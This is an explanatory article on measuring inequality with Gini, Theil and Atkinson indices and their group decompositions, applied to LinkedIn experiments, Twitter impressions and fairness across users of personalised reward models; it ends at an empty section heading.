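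Large samples help less when a few accounts are enormous. Fontanari, Taleb and Cirillo (2017), in *Gini estimation under infinite variance*, simulated a Pareto distribution with a true Gini index of 0.833, in which raising any threshold tenfold leaves only 8% as many people above it. Samples of 1,000 people averaged 0.711, and samples of ten million still averaged only 0.802, because most samples miss the rarest and largest values. Estimating how quickly the tail thins out and calculating the Gini index from that gave 0.833 with 1,000 people, but only because the data followed a Pareto distribution. GE(2) is affected more than the Gini index. Its noise is the easiest to subtract, but it is the least suitable index for a network with celebrities because the variance of this distribution is infinite and the sample value tends to keep growing as the sample does.

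Taleb (2015) argues in *How to (Not) Estimate Gini Coefficients for Fat Tailed Variables* that even complete data don't allow comparisons between countries of different sizes or between years. That goes too far if an operator only wants to describe how last month's impressions were distributed, because a log of every account does so exactly. The objection is stronger when the operator treats a change in the index as evidence about the software. Suppose two test groups each contain 1,000 authors with 100 impressions apiece, and one group also happens to include an author with 100,000. The Gini index is 0.50 for the group with the extra author and 0 for the other.

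### LinkedIn's standard error

To tell whether two versions of a feature affect inequality differently, an operator needs to know how much the index would vary between random samples of users. Saint-Jacques and colleagues derived a large-sample standard error for the Atkinson index. For a given ε other than 1, the index depends only on the mean outcome and the mean of the outcomes raised to the power 1 − ε. With a large sample of independent users, both means are approximately normally distributed around their true values, by the central limit theorem. The delta method then approximates the index as a linear function of the two means near those values, so its variance can be calculated from their variances and covariance. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of users.

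For example, suppose each version of a feature has 10,000 users whose outcomes are distributed like those of the ten users in the earlier example. At ε = 0.5 the index is 0.206 with a standard error of 0.0018. The standard error of the difference between versions is 0.0025, so a difference below about 0.005 could easily be due to chance.

Saint-Jacques and colleagues checked the formula against the bootstrap. On real LinkedIn data, the two variances typically agreed to within 4%, so the standard errors agreed to within about 2%. On artificial data, the bootstrap variance was up to 5% lower than the formula's with 100 users and nearly identical with 10,000 or more.

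This is good evidence for LinkedIn's own metrics, but the formula requires a finite variance and independent users. Authors who compete for places in the same feeds aren't independent. Fontanari and colleagues prove that the normal approximation for the Gini index fails when the variance is infinite. Muñoz, Pavía and Álvarez-Verdejo (2026) found in *A practical guide to proper estimation and inference of the Gini index* that a popular regression-based formula seriously understates the index's variance in skewed data. They got the most accurate intervals from the jackknife, which recalculates the index with each user left out in turn. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2023) avoids the normal approximation by using guaranteed bounds.

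A correct standard error doesn't remove the noise within each user's count. If both versions of a feature produce the same average count over the same period, this noise inflates the index for both versions about equally and mostly cancels out of the comparison. It doesn't cancel if one version raises the average. Suppose every user has the same true rate, and the new version raises it from 1 to 1.25 outputs a day. In a one-day test, the Atkinson index at ε = 0.5 falls from 0.40 to 0.33. With 10,000 users per version, this drop is more than ten times its standard error, so the operator would wrongly report a highly significant reduction in inequality.

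## What a total index reveals about hidden groups

Swapping two users' outcomes leaves the Gini, Theil and Atkinson indices unchanged, so none of them depends on who belongs to which group. Suppose the ten users with 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 10 and 20 thousand impressions are five women and five men, but the operator doesn't know which are which. The table shows two of the possible groupings.

| | Women's impressions (thousands) | Men's impressions (thousands) | Women's mean ÷ men's mean | Gini | Theil |
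|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal grouping | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 4, 10, 20 | 1.8 ÷ 8.2 = 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Near-equal grouping | 3, 3, 4, 4, 10 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 20 | 4.8 ÷ 5.2 = 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The indices are identical, even though one ratio is far below the four-fifths threshold and the other passes it. A high index is therefore not evidence of disparate impact. In a large population, the index can be high when there is almost no gap between groups. A network of 100,000 copies of these ten users would still have a Gini index of 0.50, but two random halves of its million users would almost certainly have means within 1% of each other.

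A falling index also does not show that a gap between groups has narrowed. In the earlier table of four accounts, the Gini index falls from division B to division C even though a gap opens between women and men.

A very low index is more informative, because it leaves little room for a gap between any two groups.

### Splitting the total into two parts

The generalized entropy indices, which include the Theil index and GE(2), split exactly into inequality within groups and inequality between them. If group g has a share p_g of the users, a mean of μ_g and an index of GE_g(α) among its own members, then:

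GE(α) = Σ_g p_g (μ_g/μ)^α GE_g(α) + GE(α) of the group means

The sum is the within-group component. The last term is the between-group component, which is the index that would remain if every user received their group's mean. For the Theil index, each group's weight is simply s_g, its share of the total outcome:

T = Σ_g s_g T_g + Σ_g s_g ln(s_g/p_g)

In the unequal grouping, the women receive 18% of the impressions and the men receive 82%. The Theil index is 0.09 among the women and 0.27 among the men. The within-group component is 0.24 and the between-group component is 0.22, for a total of 0.46. In the near-equal grouping, the between-group component is only 0.0008, so nearly all the inequality is within the groups.

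Bourguignon (1979), in *Decomposable Income Inequality Measures*, gave an early definition of additive decomposability, which means that an index splits exactly into inequality within groups and inequality between them. Shorrocks (1980), in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, then derived every index that has this property under fairly weak conditions. Those that are also scale invariant, meaning they don't change when every value is multiplied by the same positive number, form a single family with one parameter, the generalized entropy indices. Speicher and colleagues summarise this result too broadly when they write that no other differentiable family satisfies replication and scale invariance, since the Atkinson index satisfies both but isn't additively decomposable.

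Using the wrong weights can make the between-group component negative. *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (Komarova, 2026) gives an example with three people. Two form a group and have $0 and $46,500, and the third has $43,500. If an analyst weights the groups' Theil indices by population instead of income and subtracts the result from the total, the between-group component is −0.06, even though the third person has nearly twice the other group's mean. Population weights are correct only for the mean log deviation.

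Closing the gap between groups can also lower an index by a different amount than its between-group component. If the operator scaled the women's impressions up and the men's down until both groups averaged 5,000, the Theil index would fall by 0.28, although its between-group component is 0.22. It would fall further because the women's smaller internal inequality would have a weight of 50% instead of 18%. The mean log deviation would fall by 0.26, the same as its between-group component, because its weights don't depend on the groups' means.

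### A ceiling on every hidden gap

The within-group component is a sum of nonnegative indices with positive weights, so it can't be negative, and the between-group component can't exceed the total. As Speicher and colleagues observe, limiting the total therefore limits both parts. This holds for every possible grouping, so the operator needs neither labels nor a list of the groups that might matter.

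Suppose a hidden group contains a share p of the users and receives a share s of the outcome. Everyone else forms the other group, and the Theil index sets this limit:

s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)) ≤ T

If T is 0.01, for example, any half of the users receives at least 43% of the outcome, so their mean is at least 75% of the other half's. If T is 0.46, as for the ten users, that minimum share falls to 6%.

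The Gini index sets a simpler limit:

|p − s| ≤ G

This follows from the Lorenz curve. If a group with a share p of the users has a share s of the outcome, the lowest p of users can't have more than s, so the curve passes through or below the point (p, s). Because the curve bends upwards, the area between it and the diagonal is at least that of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (p, s) and (1, 1), which is (p − s)/2. The Gini index is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal, so it is at least p − s. If the group has more than its share, the same argument applies to everyone else. Komarova proves the corresponding result algebraically for three people.

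GE(2) gives a limit in terms of the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. With two groups, its between-group component is (p − s)² ÷ (2p(1 − p)). Since GE(2) is half the squared coefficient of variation:

|p − s| ≤ CV × √(p(1 − p))

For a group of five of the ten users, neither of the last two limits rules out any possible share. The Gini index of 0.50 allows the group's share to be 50 percentage points below its 50% of the users, which is zero, and the coefficient of variation of 1.11 allows an even larger difference.

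### The exact answer from the Lorenz curve

An operator who can calculate an index has the full list of outcomes, which puts a tighter limit on how badly off a hidden group could be than any single index does. A group that makes up a share p of users cannot have a lower mean outcome than the same share of users with the lowest outcomes. If L(p) is the height of the Lorenz curve at p, the lowest possible group mean is L(p)/p times the mean for all users.

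The five users with the fewest impressions have 18% of the total, so their mean is 0.18/0.5, or 0.36, times the average of 5,000, which is 1,800. A group of five could consist of exactly these users, so its mean could be as low as 1,800 but no lower. The women in the unequal grouping have this mean. The best-off possible group of a given size consists of the users with the most impressions, and here the top 10% have four times the average.

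Some training methods use a similar idea to protect the worst-off group of a given size without identifying its members. For measurement, the limits based on indices are still useful to a regulator or researcher who has a published Gini or Theil index but not the Lorenz curve.

### How low the index must be

The table applies these limits to the four-fifths threshold. For each group size, it shows how low an index must be to guarantee, without other information, that no group of that size has a mean below four-fifths of everyone else's.

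| Group's share of users | Smallest share of outcome that passes | Highest Gini | Highest Theil | Highest coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.4% | 0.056 | 0.0062 | 0.111 |
| 20% | 16.7% | 0.033 | 0.0036 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 8.2% | 0.018 | 0.0020 | 0.061 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.020 |

A Gini index below about 0.018, or a Theil index below about 0.002, is enough to protect every group that contains between 10% and 90% of users. A distribution with a higher index may still protect every 10% group, but the operator would need the Lorenz curve to check that the lowest 10% of users have at least 8.2% of the total.

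Small groups are the hardest to protect because they contribute so little to the total index. If 1% of users average half as much as everyone else, their disadvantage adds only 0.0015 to the between-group component of the Theil index. Speicher and colleagues make a related point about a classifier with false positive rates of 80% for one group and 60% for another. If the group with the higher rate contains 70% of the people concerned, the between-group part of GE(2) is 0.06. If it contains only 30%, that part is 0.04, although the gap is still 20 percentage points.

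The four-fifths rule concerns selection rates, and applying it to average impressions has no legal authority. For selection decisions, an employer can almost never be sure from the total alone that no hidden group fails the rule. Suppose an employer rejects 20 of 1,000 applicants. All 20 could belong to a hidden group of 100, whose selection rate would then be 80% against 100% for everyone else. One more rejection could bring the ratio below four-fifths. So an employer who knows only the total can rule out a failing 10% group only by accepting at least 98% of applicants.

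Social networks are far from these values. Lazovich and colleagues found Gini indices above 0.95 on Twitter for impressions and for every other kind of engagement they measured. A Gini index that high sets no lower limit on the outcome of any group with less than 95% of authors. The Lorenz curve doesn't help much either, because at least a fifth of authors had received no likes, so it can't rule out a hidden group of that size in which nobody received any.

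Chance alone can also push an index over the limit. If a system treats everyone identically and outputs arrive independently, the Gini index falls below 0.018 only when users average more than 900 outputs each. Noise in the log makes the ceiling higher than necessary, but the ceiling still holds for large groups because chance differences average out among their members.

Removing the noise can make a useless ceiling useful. In the earlier example, where half the authors have three times the rate of the other half, GE(2) for a one-day log is 0.625, which sets no limit on the gap for a group of that size. Subtracting the Poisson noise leaves 0.125, which corresponds to a coefficient of variation of 0.5. Any half of the authors must then receive at least 25% of the impressions in expectation, so its mean is at least a third of the other half's, which is the actual gap in this example. With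 real data, the operator should use the upper end of a confidence interval for the corrected index, because the estimate might be too low.

The ceiling is most useful for outcomes that are nearly equal, such as the success rates of a reliable chatbot. Suppose users' true success rates average 95%, with a coefficient of variation of 0.05. The success rate of a group containing 10% of users could then be as low as 81%, against 97% for everyone else, and the ratio of 0.84 passes. But that group would experience failures 5.6 times as often as everyone else, at 19% against 3.4%. An operator who wants to rule out a large gap in failures must apply the ceiling to failure rates, which are much less equal in this example.

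### Similar totals, different group gaps

The total index sets an upper limit on the between-group component but doesn't determine its size. Speicher and colleagues prove that this component can make up anywhere from none to all of the total, depending on the outcomes. They also measured the total and the between-group component on real data, including records the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016 about defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending.

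They trained their own classifiers on 5,786 of these defendants to predict who would commit a crime within two years. They scored each defendant's benefit as before, from 0 for being wrongly labelled high risk to 2 for being wrongly labelled low risk. They then varied the share of defendants that each classifier labelled high risk. For the logistic regression classifier, GE(2) over all defendants peaked near 0.6, while the between-group component for combinations of race and sex never exceeded about 0.01.

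*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book, reports the same imbalance in incomes, where the between-group contribution is often much smaller than the within-group one. But a small share of the total can still be a serious gap. With two groups of equal size, a between-group GE(2) of 0.01 means that one group's mean benefit is only 75% of the other's. The total alone would not rule out a much larger gap. At ordinary decision thresholds, the logistic regression had a total of 0.145, which is consistent with a ratio between the group means as low as 0.30, and a total of 0.6 is consistent with any ratio.

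Three of the classifiers had nearly the same accuracy (65% to 67%) and total index (0.134 to 0.151). But under several groupings, including sex alone, the between-group component was a much smaller share of the total for the random forest than for the other two. A court comparing only the totals would have learned almost nothing about which of the three had the smallest gap between men and women.

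The two parts can also move in opposite directions. Speicher and colleagues trained classifiers on US census records of 44,434 people to predict who earns more than $50,000. As the classifiers gave the favourable label to fewer people, the total rose throughout, but the between-group component fell almost to zero, rose, fell again and then reached its maximum. Over part of that range, an operator watching only the total would have seen unfairness increase while the gaps between groups shrank.

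In another test on the COMPAS records, Speicher and colleagues applied a method for reducing the gap between white and non-white defendants in how often the classifier wrongly labelled them high risk. As they tightened the constraint, the between-group component fell, but inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily. Total inequality also rose over part of the range, and at some settings it was higher than without any constraint. The total was therefore a misleading guide to avoiding racial disparity here, because it sometimes rose as the gap narrowed.

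Speicher and colleagues prove a result that helps explain this. Among all classifiers that meet the same accuracy requirement, they compare one with the lowest total to one with the lowest between-group component. If their between-group components differ, the second classifier must have a higher total, and therefore more inequality within groups. Because the first classifier has the lowest achievable total, the result doesn't imply that narrowing a gap always raises the total of a classifier already in use.

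One reason they give for the small between-group component is that a handful of groups can't capture differences among thousands of individuals. Dividing the defendants into more groups, by age as well as race and sex, raised the between-group share of the total. They prove that combining two ways of dividing people can never lower the between-group component.

Suppose the near-equal grouping of the ten users is by sex and the unequal one is by race. The between-group component of the Theil index is 0.0008 for sex and 0.22 for race, but 0.40 for the four combinations of the two. If the users were divided further until each was a separate group, the component would equal the total of 0.46. A ceiling based on the total therefore also covers combinations such as Black women.

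On a particular platform, the total index and the gaps between groups may still usually fall together. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on Twitter.

### Why the Gini index leaves a remainder

The Gini index splits exactly into the usual within-group and between-group components only when the groups' ranges don't overlap. *Within-group inequality* (Fleurbaey, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) shows that with two groups, the between-group component is |p − s|, where p is one group's share of users and s is its share of the outcome. The within-group component is the sum of each group's Gini index multiplied by both of that group's shares. The table applies these formulas to the ten users.

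| | Between groups | Within groups | Remainder | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal grouping | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Near-equal grouping | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

The remainder arises because the Gini index adds up the gaps between pairs of users regardless of which user has more. In the near-equal grouping, the gaps between the man with 20,000 impressions and each of the five women add up to 76,000 in his favor, while the gaps between the other four men and the women add up to 66,000 in the women's favor. The difference between the group means reflects only the net 10,000 in the men's favor, but the Gini index counts all 142,000. In the unequal grouping, no woman has more impressions than any man, so no gaps cancel out and there is no remainder.

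*Inequality Decomposition Analysis and the Gini Coefficient Revisited* calls this term "troublesome and little understood" and identifies it as an area on the Lorenz diagram. The term is never negative, so the limit |p − s| ≤ G holds even when groups overlap.

Heikkuri and Schief (2026), in *Subgroup Decomposition of the Gini Coefficient*, derived a different split whose two parts add up exactly to the total, so it is no longer accurate to say that the Gini index can't be decomposed without a remainder. But their between-group part does not measure a gap in means. Komarova works out the formula for three people, and it can be applied to a group of two with 1 and 3 impressions and a group of one with 2. Both groups have a mean of 2, yet half of the total Gini index of 0.22 counts as between-group inequality, because outcomes are distributed differently within the two groups. Someone testing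 for a difference in average outcomes would still need the older between-group component.

### Why the Atkinson index doesn't add up

An analyst can calculate the total Atkinson index from each group's size, mean and Atkinson index, but not by adding. Shorrocks (1984), in *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, proved that any index an analyst can build up from groups in this way must be a transformation of one that splits additively. At ε = 1, the Atkinson index is 1 − e^(−M), where M is the mean log deviation. M has two parts that add up, so the corresponding parts of the Atkinson index combine by multiplication:

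1 − A = (1 − A_within) × (1 − A_between)

In the unequal grouping, the Atkinson index at ε = 1 is 0.087 among the women, 0.237 among the men and 0.232 between the groups. The women's and men's indices combine into a within-group component of 0.165. Subtracting the within-group and between-group components from 1 gives 0.835 and 0.768. Their product is 0.641, so the total index is 1 − 0.641, or about 0.36. Adding the women's and men's indices would instead give 0.32, and adding the between-group index as well would give 0.56.

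The ceiling on hidden gaps still holds after the transformation, because the Atkinson index always rises with M. To guarantee that no group making up 10% of users has a mean below four-fifths of everyone else's, the index must be below about 0.002 at ε = 1, or about 0.001 at ε = 0.5.

In a footnote, Lazovich and colleagues incorrectly write that the total Atkinson index is the sum of the subgroups' Atkinson indices, and that the total Gini index is the population-weighted average of the subgroups' Gini indices. The economist Stephen Jenkins correctly classifies the Atkinson index as "decomposable but not additively" and the Gini index as not decomposable. The mistake doesn't affect the Twitter measurements, which used neither formula, but it would matter to anyone looking for disparate impact, because both formulas omit inequality between groups. If there were equal numbers of women and men,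 and every woman had 65 impressions and every man 90, both formulas would give a total of zero, but the actual Gini index would be 0.08.

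## How LinkedIn, Twitter and language-model researchers have used the indices

Engineers at LinkedIn, the professional networking site, try out new features on randomly chosen members and compare them with members who keep the old version, a method known as A/B testing. They usually compare averages. Saint-Jacques and colleagues point out how much an average can hide. On a site where ten members each visit once a day, a feature that doubles total visits might double everyone's visits, or it might more than quadruple some people's and drive others away. So LinkedIn also calculated the Atkinson index for each version and took the difference:

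δ = A(new version) − A(old version)

Because each member is assigned a version at random, the feature probably caused any difference too large to be sampling error. This is a big advantage over tracking the index from month to month, when the season, new members and the length of the log can all change it.

Saint-Jacques and colleagues interpret a rise of 0.01 in the index as meaning that a judge with the chosen inequality aversion would rather give up 1% of visits than release the feature. The exact share is higher because the judge values a distribution at its total multiplied by one minus the index. It equals the rise divided by one minus the starting index, so a rise of 0.01 is equivalent to losing 1.3% of visits if the index starts at 0.21 and 2% if it starts at 0.50.

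### Choosing ε by asking for a price

Saint-Jacques and colleagues find a decision-maker's ε by asking them to imagine running a company that expects a million sessions a week, 95% of them from the more active half of its users. Engineers can change the split to 70/30, but the total will fall. The decision-maker names the lowest total they would accept, and ε is the value at which the two outcomes are equally good under the Atkinson index. The table shows the ε for several possible answers.

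| Lowest acceptable total | Implied ε |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 900,000 | 0.22 |
| 749,000 | 0.5 |
| 476,000 | 1 |
| 226,000 | 2 |

A manager who would give up a tenth of the company's traffic for a much more even split has an ε of only 0.22. Few managers would give up half of it, so this method will rarely produce an ε of 1 or more. It also leaves out the users, who might feel differently about being left behind. A single question is also weak evidence of anyone's ε, because in the Finnish survey described earlier, the same people's answers implied values below 0.5 or above 3, depending on how the researchers asked.

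### From the test to the whole site

LinkedIn has a method for estimating how a feature that targets only some members affects the Atkinson index for the whole site. For a given ε, the index depends only on the number of members, the sum of their outcomes and the sum of each outcome raised to the power 1 − ε. An analyst can therefore scale up both sums from the test and add the sums for everybody else.

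The earlier example of a feature for members with medium or high activity can be scaled up from ten members to a million. The feature raises 200,000 members from five weekly visits to eight, leaves another 100,000 at ten, and isn't offered to the 700,000 who visit once a week. The test gives it to 30,000 of the 300,000 targeted members and keeps another 30,000 on the old version. With ε at 0.5, the analyst adds up the visits and the square roots of the visits in each test group, multiplies both sums by ten, and adds the corresponding sums for the 700,000 members outside the test.

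| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly visits, whole site | 2.7 million | 3.3 million |
| Atkinson index, targeted members | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| Atkinson index, whole site | 0.207 | 0.242 |
| Mean × (1 − Atkinson), whole site | 2.14 | 2.50 |

The site-wide index rises, but so does the last row. The feature gives some members more and takes nothing from anyone, so the judge with an ε of 0.5 would want it, but an alarm based on the site-wide index would go off.

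Saint-Jacques and colleagues wrongly describe the Atkinson index as an average of the indices for subpopulations, but this doesn't affect the calculation, which adds the two sums and not the indices. The extrapolation is a more serious problem because it assumes a feature will affect everyone in the target group as it affected the few who tested it, which is doubtful on a jobs site. If 30,000 members hear about vacancies early, they gain an advantage over their competitors that they lose once everybody hears at the same time.

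### The monthly review

LinkedIn applied the method to every experiment it had run over the past year. Its system had to handle thousands of simultaneous experiments and dozens of metrics. Each month a core team picked the experiments that had raised or lowered inequality the most, asked the people responsible what they had been trying to do, and met them to decide on next steps. Teams that had reduced inequality often invested more in the same direction. When an experiment had increased inequality, the core team usually recommended looking more closely at who had gained and who had lost, for instance by country or by the strength of members' networks.

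Ghosh and colleagues write that LinkedIn reduces bias by avoiding versions that increase overall inequality. Saint-Jacques and colleagues describe a looser process of a meeting and a recommendation, with no rule that a team must drop a feature that increases inequality. They mention one case that ended in cancellation, in which a team had promoted part of the site without hurting the other parts on average, but inequality in engagement went up.

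The effects they found, good and bad, were often unintended. Sending new members one or two notifications in their first week brought back people who might otherwise have dropped out. Improvements to a version of the app for slow connections also helped the least active members most. Bundling notifications lowered inequality for a different reason. A member whose post attracts 55 reactions might get a few combined notifications instead of 55 separate ones, and this mainly affects people who already use the site a lot. If they visited less as a result, their lower activity would have reduced the index whether or not they liked getting fewer notifications.

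Picking the largest effects each month also favours flukes. If 1,000 experiments have 20 metrics each and none of the experiments affects inequality, about 1,000 of the 20,000 comparisons will still be significant at the usual 5% level. The largest effects will tend to come from the smallest experiments, which have the most noise. Repeating an experiment before drawing lessons from it would remove most of these flukes.

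### Instant job notifications

LinkedIn's main published example is a feature that alerts active job-seekers within minutes when somebody posts a job that suits them. Saint-Jacques and colleagues report that interactions with jobs rose by 8.96%. Engagement rose by 6.72% among members with low "social capital" and by 2.66% among those with high social capital, which LinkedIn inferred from how a member's contacts are connected to each other. They also report that inequality in engagement fell, but not by how much.

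To keep the real percentages confidential, LinkedIn multiplied them by a random number from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Such a number is always positive and averages one, but it is below a half about 52% of the time and above two about 16% of the time. The published percentages therefore show the direction of each effect but not its size. If LinkedIn used the same number throughout, as the wording suggests, the ratios between them are also correct, and the feature raised engagement about 2.5 times as much among poorly connected members as among well-connected ones.

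Saint-Jacques and colleagues offer two explanations. Poorly connected members are less likely to hear about a job from people they know. And some people, especially women, hold back from applying when they see a job already has applicants, so an early alert encourages them. Both are plausible, but the published comparison groups members by network, not by sex, so it doesn't show whether women benefited more than men.

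### Would a wider gap be detected?

Saint-Jacques and colleagues argue that their method doesn't depend on a list of protected groups, because a feature that widens the gap between any two classes of users is "likely to be detected". But the index doesn't change when a feature only makes users swap outcomes, so the method can't detect a gap created that way. For example, if women and men started out equal and the most active women then traded places with the least active men, the index would miss the new gap however much data was collected.

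A less extreme example is a feature that cuts every woman's outcome by 12% and raises every man's by 12%. Suppose each version has 10,000 users, half of them women, and before the change both sexes have outcomes distributed like those of the ten users in the earlier example. The women's average falls to 79% of the men's, below the four-fifths threshold, but the Atkinson index at ε = 0.5 rises only from 0.206 to 0.209. The standard error of the difference is about 0.0025, so the experiment has roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting the rise. An 80% chance would require about 60,000 users per version. If LinkedIn recorded each user's sex, the change in the gap between men and women would be more than seven times its standard error with the original 20,000 users.

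Harm to smaller groups is even harder to detect. If a feature reduces outcomes by a fifth for 10% of users and doesn't affect anyone else, the index rises by about 0.0008, and a test needs about 770,000 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. LinkedIn has enough members for that, but a team that reviews only the month's largest effects would probably never look at a rise that small.

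The claim is more convincing for classes that already differ in activity. If well-connected members already use the site more, a feature that helps them most will stretch the top of the distribution and raise the index. Network strength, the class that Saint-Jacques and colleagues discuss most, is probably one of these classes. Sex may not be, and a company without labels cannot check whether activity differs by sex.

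### Twitter's month of impressions

Lazovich and colleagues on Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team released their study as a preprint in February 2022, and the journal *Patterns* published it later that year. They measured Twitter as it stood in August 2021, whereas LinkedIn compared two versions of a feature. They also asked which of seven inequality measures would be most useful to engineers.

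They counted the impressions (half a tweet on screen for half a second), profile clicks, likes, retweets, replies and quote tweets (retweets with a comment added) that more than 100 million authors received that month. For each measure, the Gini index was above 0.95 and the top 1% of authors received more than 70% of the total. In a June 2022 summary, Lazovich put the top 1% share at almost 80% for impressions and almost 90% for quote tweets. At 80%, the average author in the top 1% gets nearly 400 times as many impressions as the average author outside it.

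Lazovich suggested that engagement becomes more concentrated the more effort it takes from the reader. Quote tweets fit this pattern, since they were the most concentrated, but profile clicks were the least concentrated even though a click takes more effort than a glance.

Lazovich and colleagues also extended the cut-off date to count the impressions that August's tweets received up to October. This made a negligible difference to the result, because the average tweet gets most of its impressions within a few days.

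### Why they preferred the top 1% share

Lazovich and colleagues rated the seven measures on their mathematical properties, how easy they are to understand, and how they behaved with Twitter's data. The table gives the main ratings for three of them.

| | Gini | Atkinson | Top X% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts can interpret it | Low | Low | High |
| Translates into numbers of users | No | No | Yes |
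| Can focus on a chosen part of the distribution | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stable when authors are resampled | High | High | High |
| Shows large differences between distributions | Medium | Medium | High |
| Can be built up from subgroups | Yes | Yes | No |

An engineer immediately understands what it means for 1% of authors to get 80% of impressions, but hardly anyone could explain what a fall in the Gini index from 0.97 to 0.96 would mean for an author. The Gini values also varied little, from 0.95 to 1, while the top 1% share ranged from just over 70% to nearly 100%. The top share failed only the last criterion, which the Gini index should also have failed, as explained earlier.

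The list of criteria leaves out the transfer principle, which Saint-Jacques and colleagues had included in theirs, and the top share violates it. Among the ten users whose impressions range from 1,000 to 20,000, if the two smallest accounts lost everything and the two with 4,000 gained 1,000 each, the top 10% would still have 40% of the total. The Gini index would rise from 0.50 to 0.55, and the Atkinson index at ε = 0.5 would rise from 0.21 to 0.32. On Twitter, reshuffling impressions among the bottom 99% of authors would not change the top 1% share, so it is a good headline figure for concentrated attention but a poor way to find out whether the site is failing its smallest authors.

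### Recommendations from strangers

Lazovich and colleagues also split the impressions by why each tweet had appeared in a reader's timeline. In-network tweets come from accounts the reader follows, and out-of-network tweets come from other accounts. Twitter might show an out-of-network tweet because someone the reader follows had liked it, or because its software had inferred a shared interest. The top 1% of authors received about 77% of in-network impressions, but close to 99% of impressions from some kinds of out-of-network recommendation.

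Their explanation is that an in-network tweet can reach only the author's followers, so its audience should grow roughly in proportion to the author's follower count. A tweet that spreads through likes can also reach those followers' followers, so each new follower gives it many more ways to spread. To support this, they grouped authors by follower count and found that out-of-network impressions were much more unequal than in-network impressions among authors with few followers, but almost equally unequal among authors with very many.

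Part of this contrast may be arithmetic. If the software recommended only 5% of authors to strangers, the zeros for everyone else would put the Gini index at 0.95 or above. Small authors also get few impressions from strangers, and low counts inflate the index. Among identically treated authors who average half an impression each, chance alone produces an index of 0.67. The study's error bars don't account for this inflation, because they come from resampling authors and measure only how much the result depends on which authors are included.

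Even without that problem, a skewed source doesn't necessarily mean that the algorithm is unfair, because the algorithm works on a network in which a few accounts already have most of the followers. Lazovich and colleagues leave separating the effects of the algorithm and the network to future research.

*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) comes closer to measuring the software's own effect by comparing what people posted with what Twitter showed. Among the accounts its participants followed, the Gini index averaged 0.72 for tweets published (interval 0.56 to 0.87) and 0.83 for tweets shown (0.59 to 0.99). The most active tenth of accounts published more than half of the tweets, while the most shown tenth received more than 70% of the impressions. The intervals are wide, and even a random selection of the tweets would have raised the index somewhat, because a sample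 contains fewer tweets per account and is therefore noisier. Still, the increase is consistent with the worry that ranking adds to existing inequality.

### What Twitter did with the measures

Lazovich and colleagues warned that a low value on these measures shows only that one quantity is evenly spread, not that the system is fair, and that many harms can't be captured by a number. They wrote that the measures "cannot ever fully replace" comparisons between groups and should supplement them.

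Lazovich and colleagues planned to build tools that would let Twitter's engineers see the measures while developing a product, and to include the measures in A/B tests, as LinkedIn had done. In June 2022 Lazovich wrote that the team was exploring ways to put this into practice. Twitter laid off most of the team that November, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. By 2024 Lazovich was at the US Census Bureau and a co-author, Kristian Lum, was at the University of Chicago.

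It is not publicly known whether anyone at Twitter still calculates the measures. Outsiders would struggle to do so. Ghosh and colleagues, who tested the measures against voter records, collected their data through Twitter's programming interface before the company blocked that access. Even then, they could count likes and retweets but not impressions.

### Language models and their users

For a language model, the natural outcome to measure is how well the model serves each user. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) calculate a Gini index of accuracy across users for personalised reward models in *PAFO*. A reward model scores possible answers, and developers use the scores to train a chatbot or to choose among its replies. A personalised reward model also takes into account a user's past preferences. Its accuracy for a user is the share of test pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer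 that user prefers.

People with unusual tastes fare badly because most of the training data comes from people who disagree with them. To reduce this disparity, the researchers train a specialist model for each group of users with similar preferences, then train a single model to imitate the right specialist for each example. The single model needs information about a user's group only during training. They tested the method, also called PAFO, on two benchmarks, Personal-LLM and DSP. In each, they treated 15% of users as a minority because their preferences were rare. The table compares PAFO with a standard reward model and, for DSP, with a simpler method that gives minority examples more weight.

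| Benchmark and method | Accuracy, minority | Accuracy, majority | Gini index over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM, standard | 56.7% | 87.9% | 0.102 |
| Personal-LLM, PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 0.070 |
| DSP, standard | 31.5% | 78.8% | 0.142 |
| DSP, extra weight | 72.7% | 76.4% | 0.076 |
| DSP, PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% | 0.073 |

Because the groups are known, the Gini index can be split to show what someone without the labels would miss. On Personal-LLM, the between-group component falls from 0.048 to 0.023, which accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in the total. On DSP, the between-group component falls from 0.084 to 0.007, while the rest of the index rises slightly, from 0.058 to 0.066. An analyst with only the total would see that inequality on DSP had halved, but not that the minority's disadvantage had almost vanished while other differences between users had grown.

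The method with the lowest index doesn't have the smallest gap, either. On DSP, PAFO leaves the minority 4.3 percentage points behind the majority, compared with 3.7 points when minority examples get extra weight. But both groups have higher accuracy under PAFO, so it is still the better choice for both.

Accuracy is also hard to use in these indices because random guessing would get half the pairs right. The standard model's accuracy for DSP's minority users is 31.5%, which is worse than guessing and means it usually scores the answer they reject higher. Measuring accuracy from 50% instead of from zero would raise PAFO's Gini index on Personal-LLM from 0.07 to 0.16, but it would give DSP's minority users a negative average under the standard model. Testing each user on only a few pairs also adds noise. If every user's true accuracy were 89% and each had 20 test pairs, chance alone would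 produce a Gini index of about 0.04.

According to Zhao, Ni and colleagues, research on personalised reward models mostly aims for good average performance and rarely examines how that performance is distributed across users.

### Countries, questions and websites

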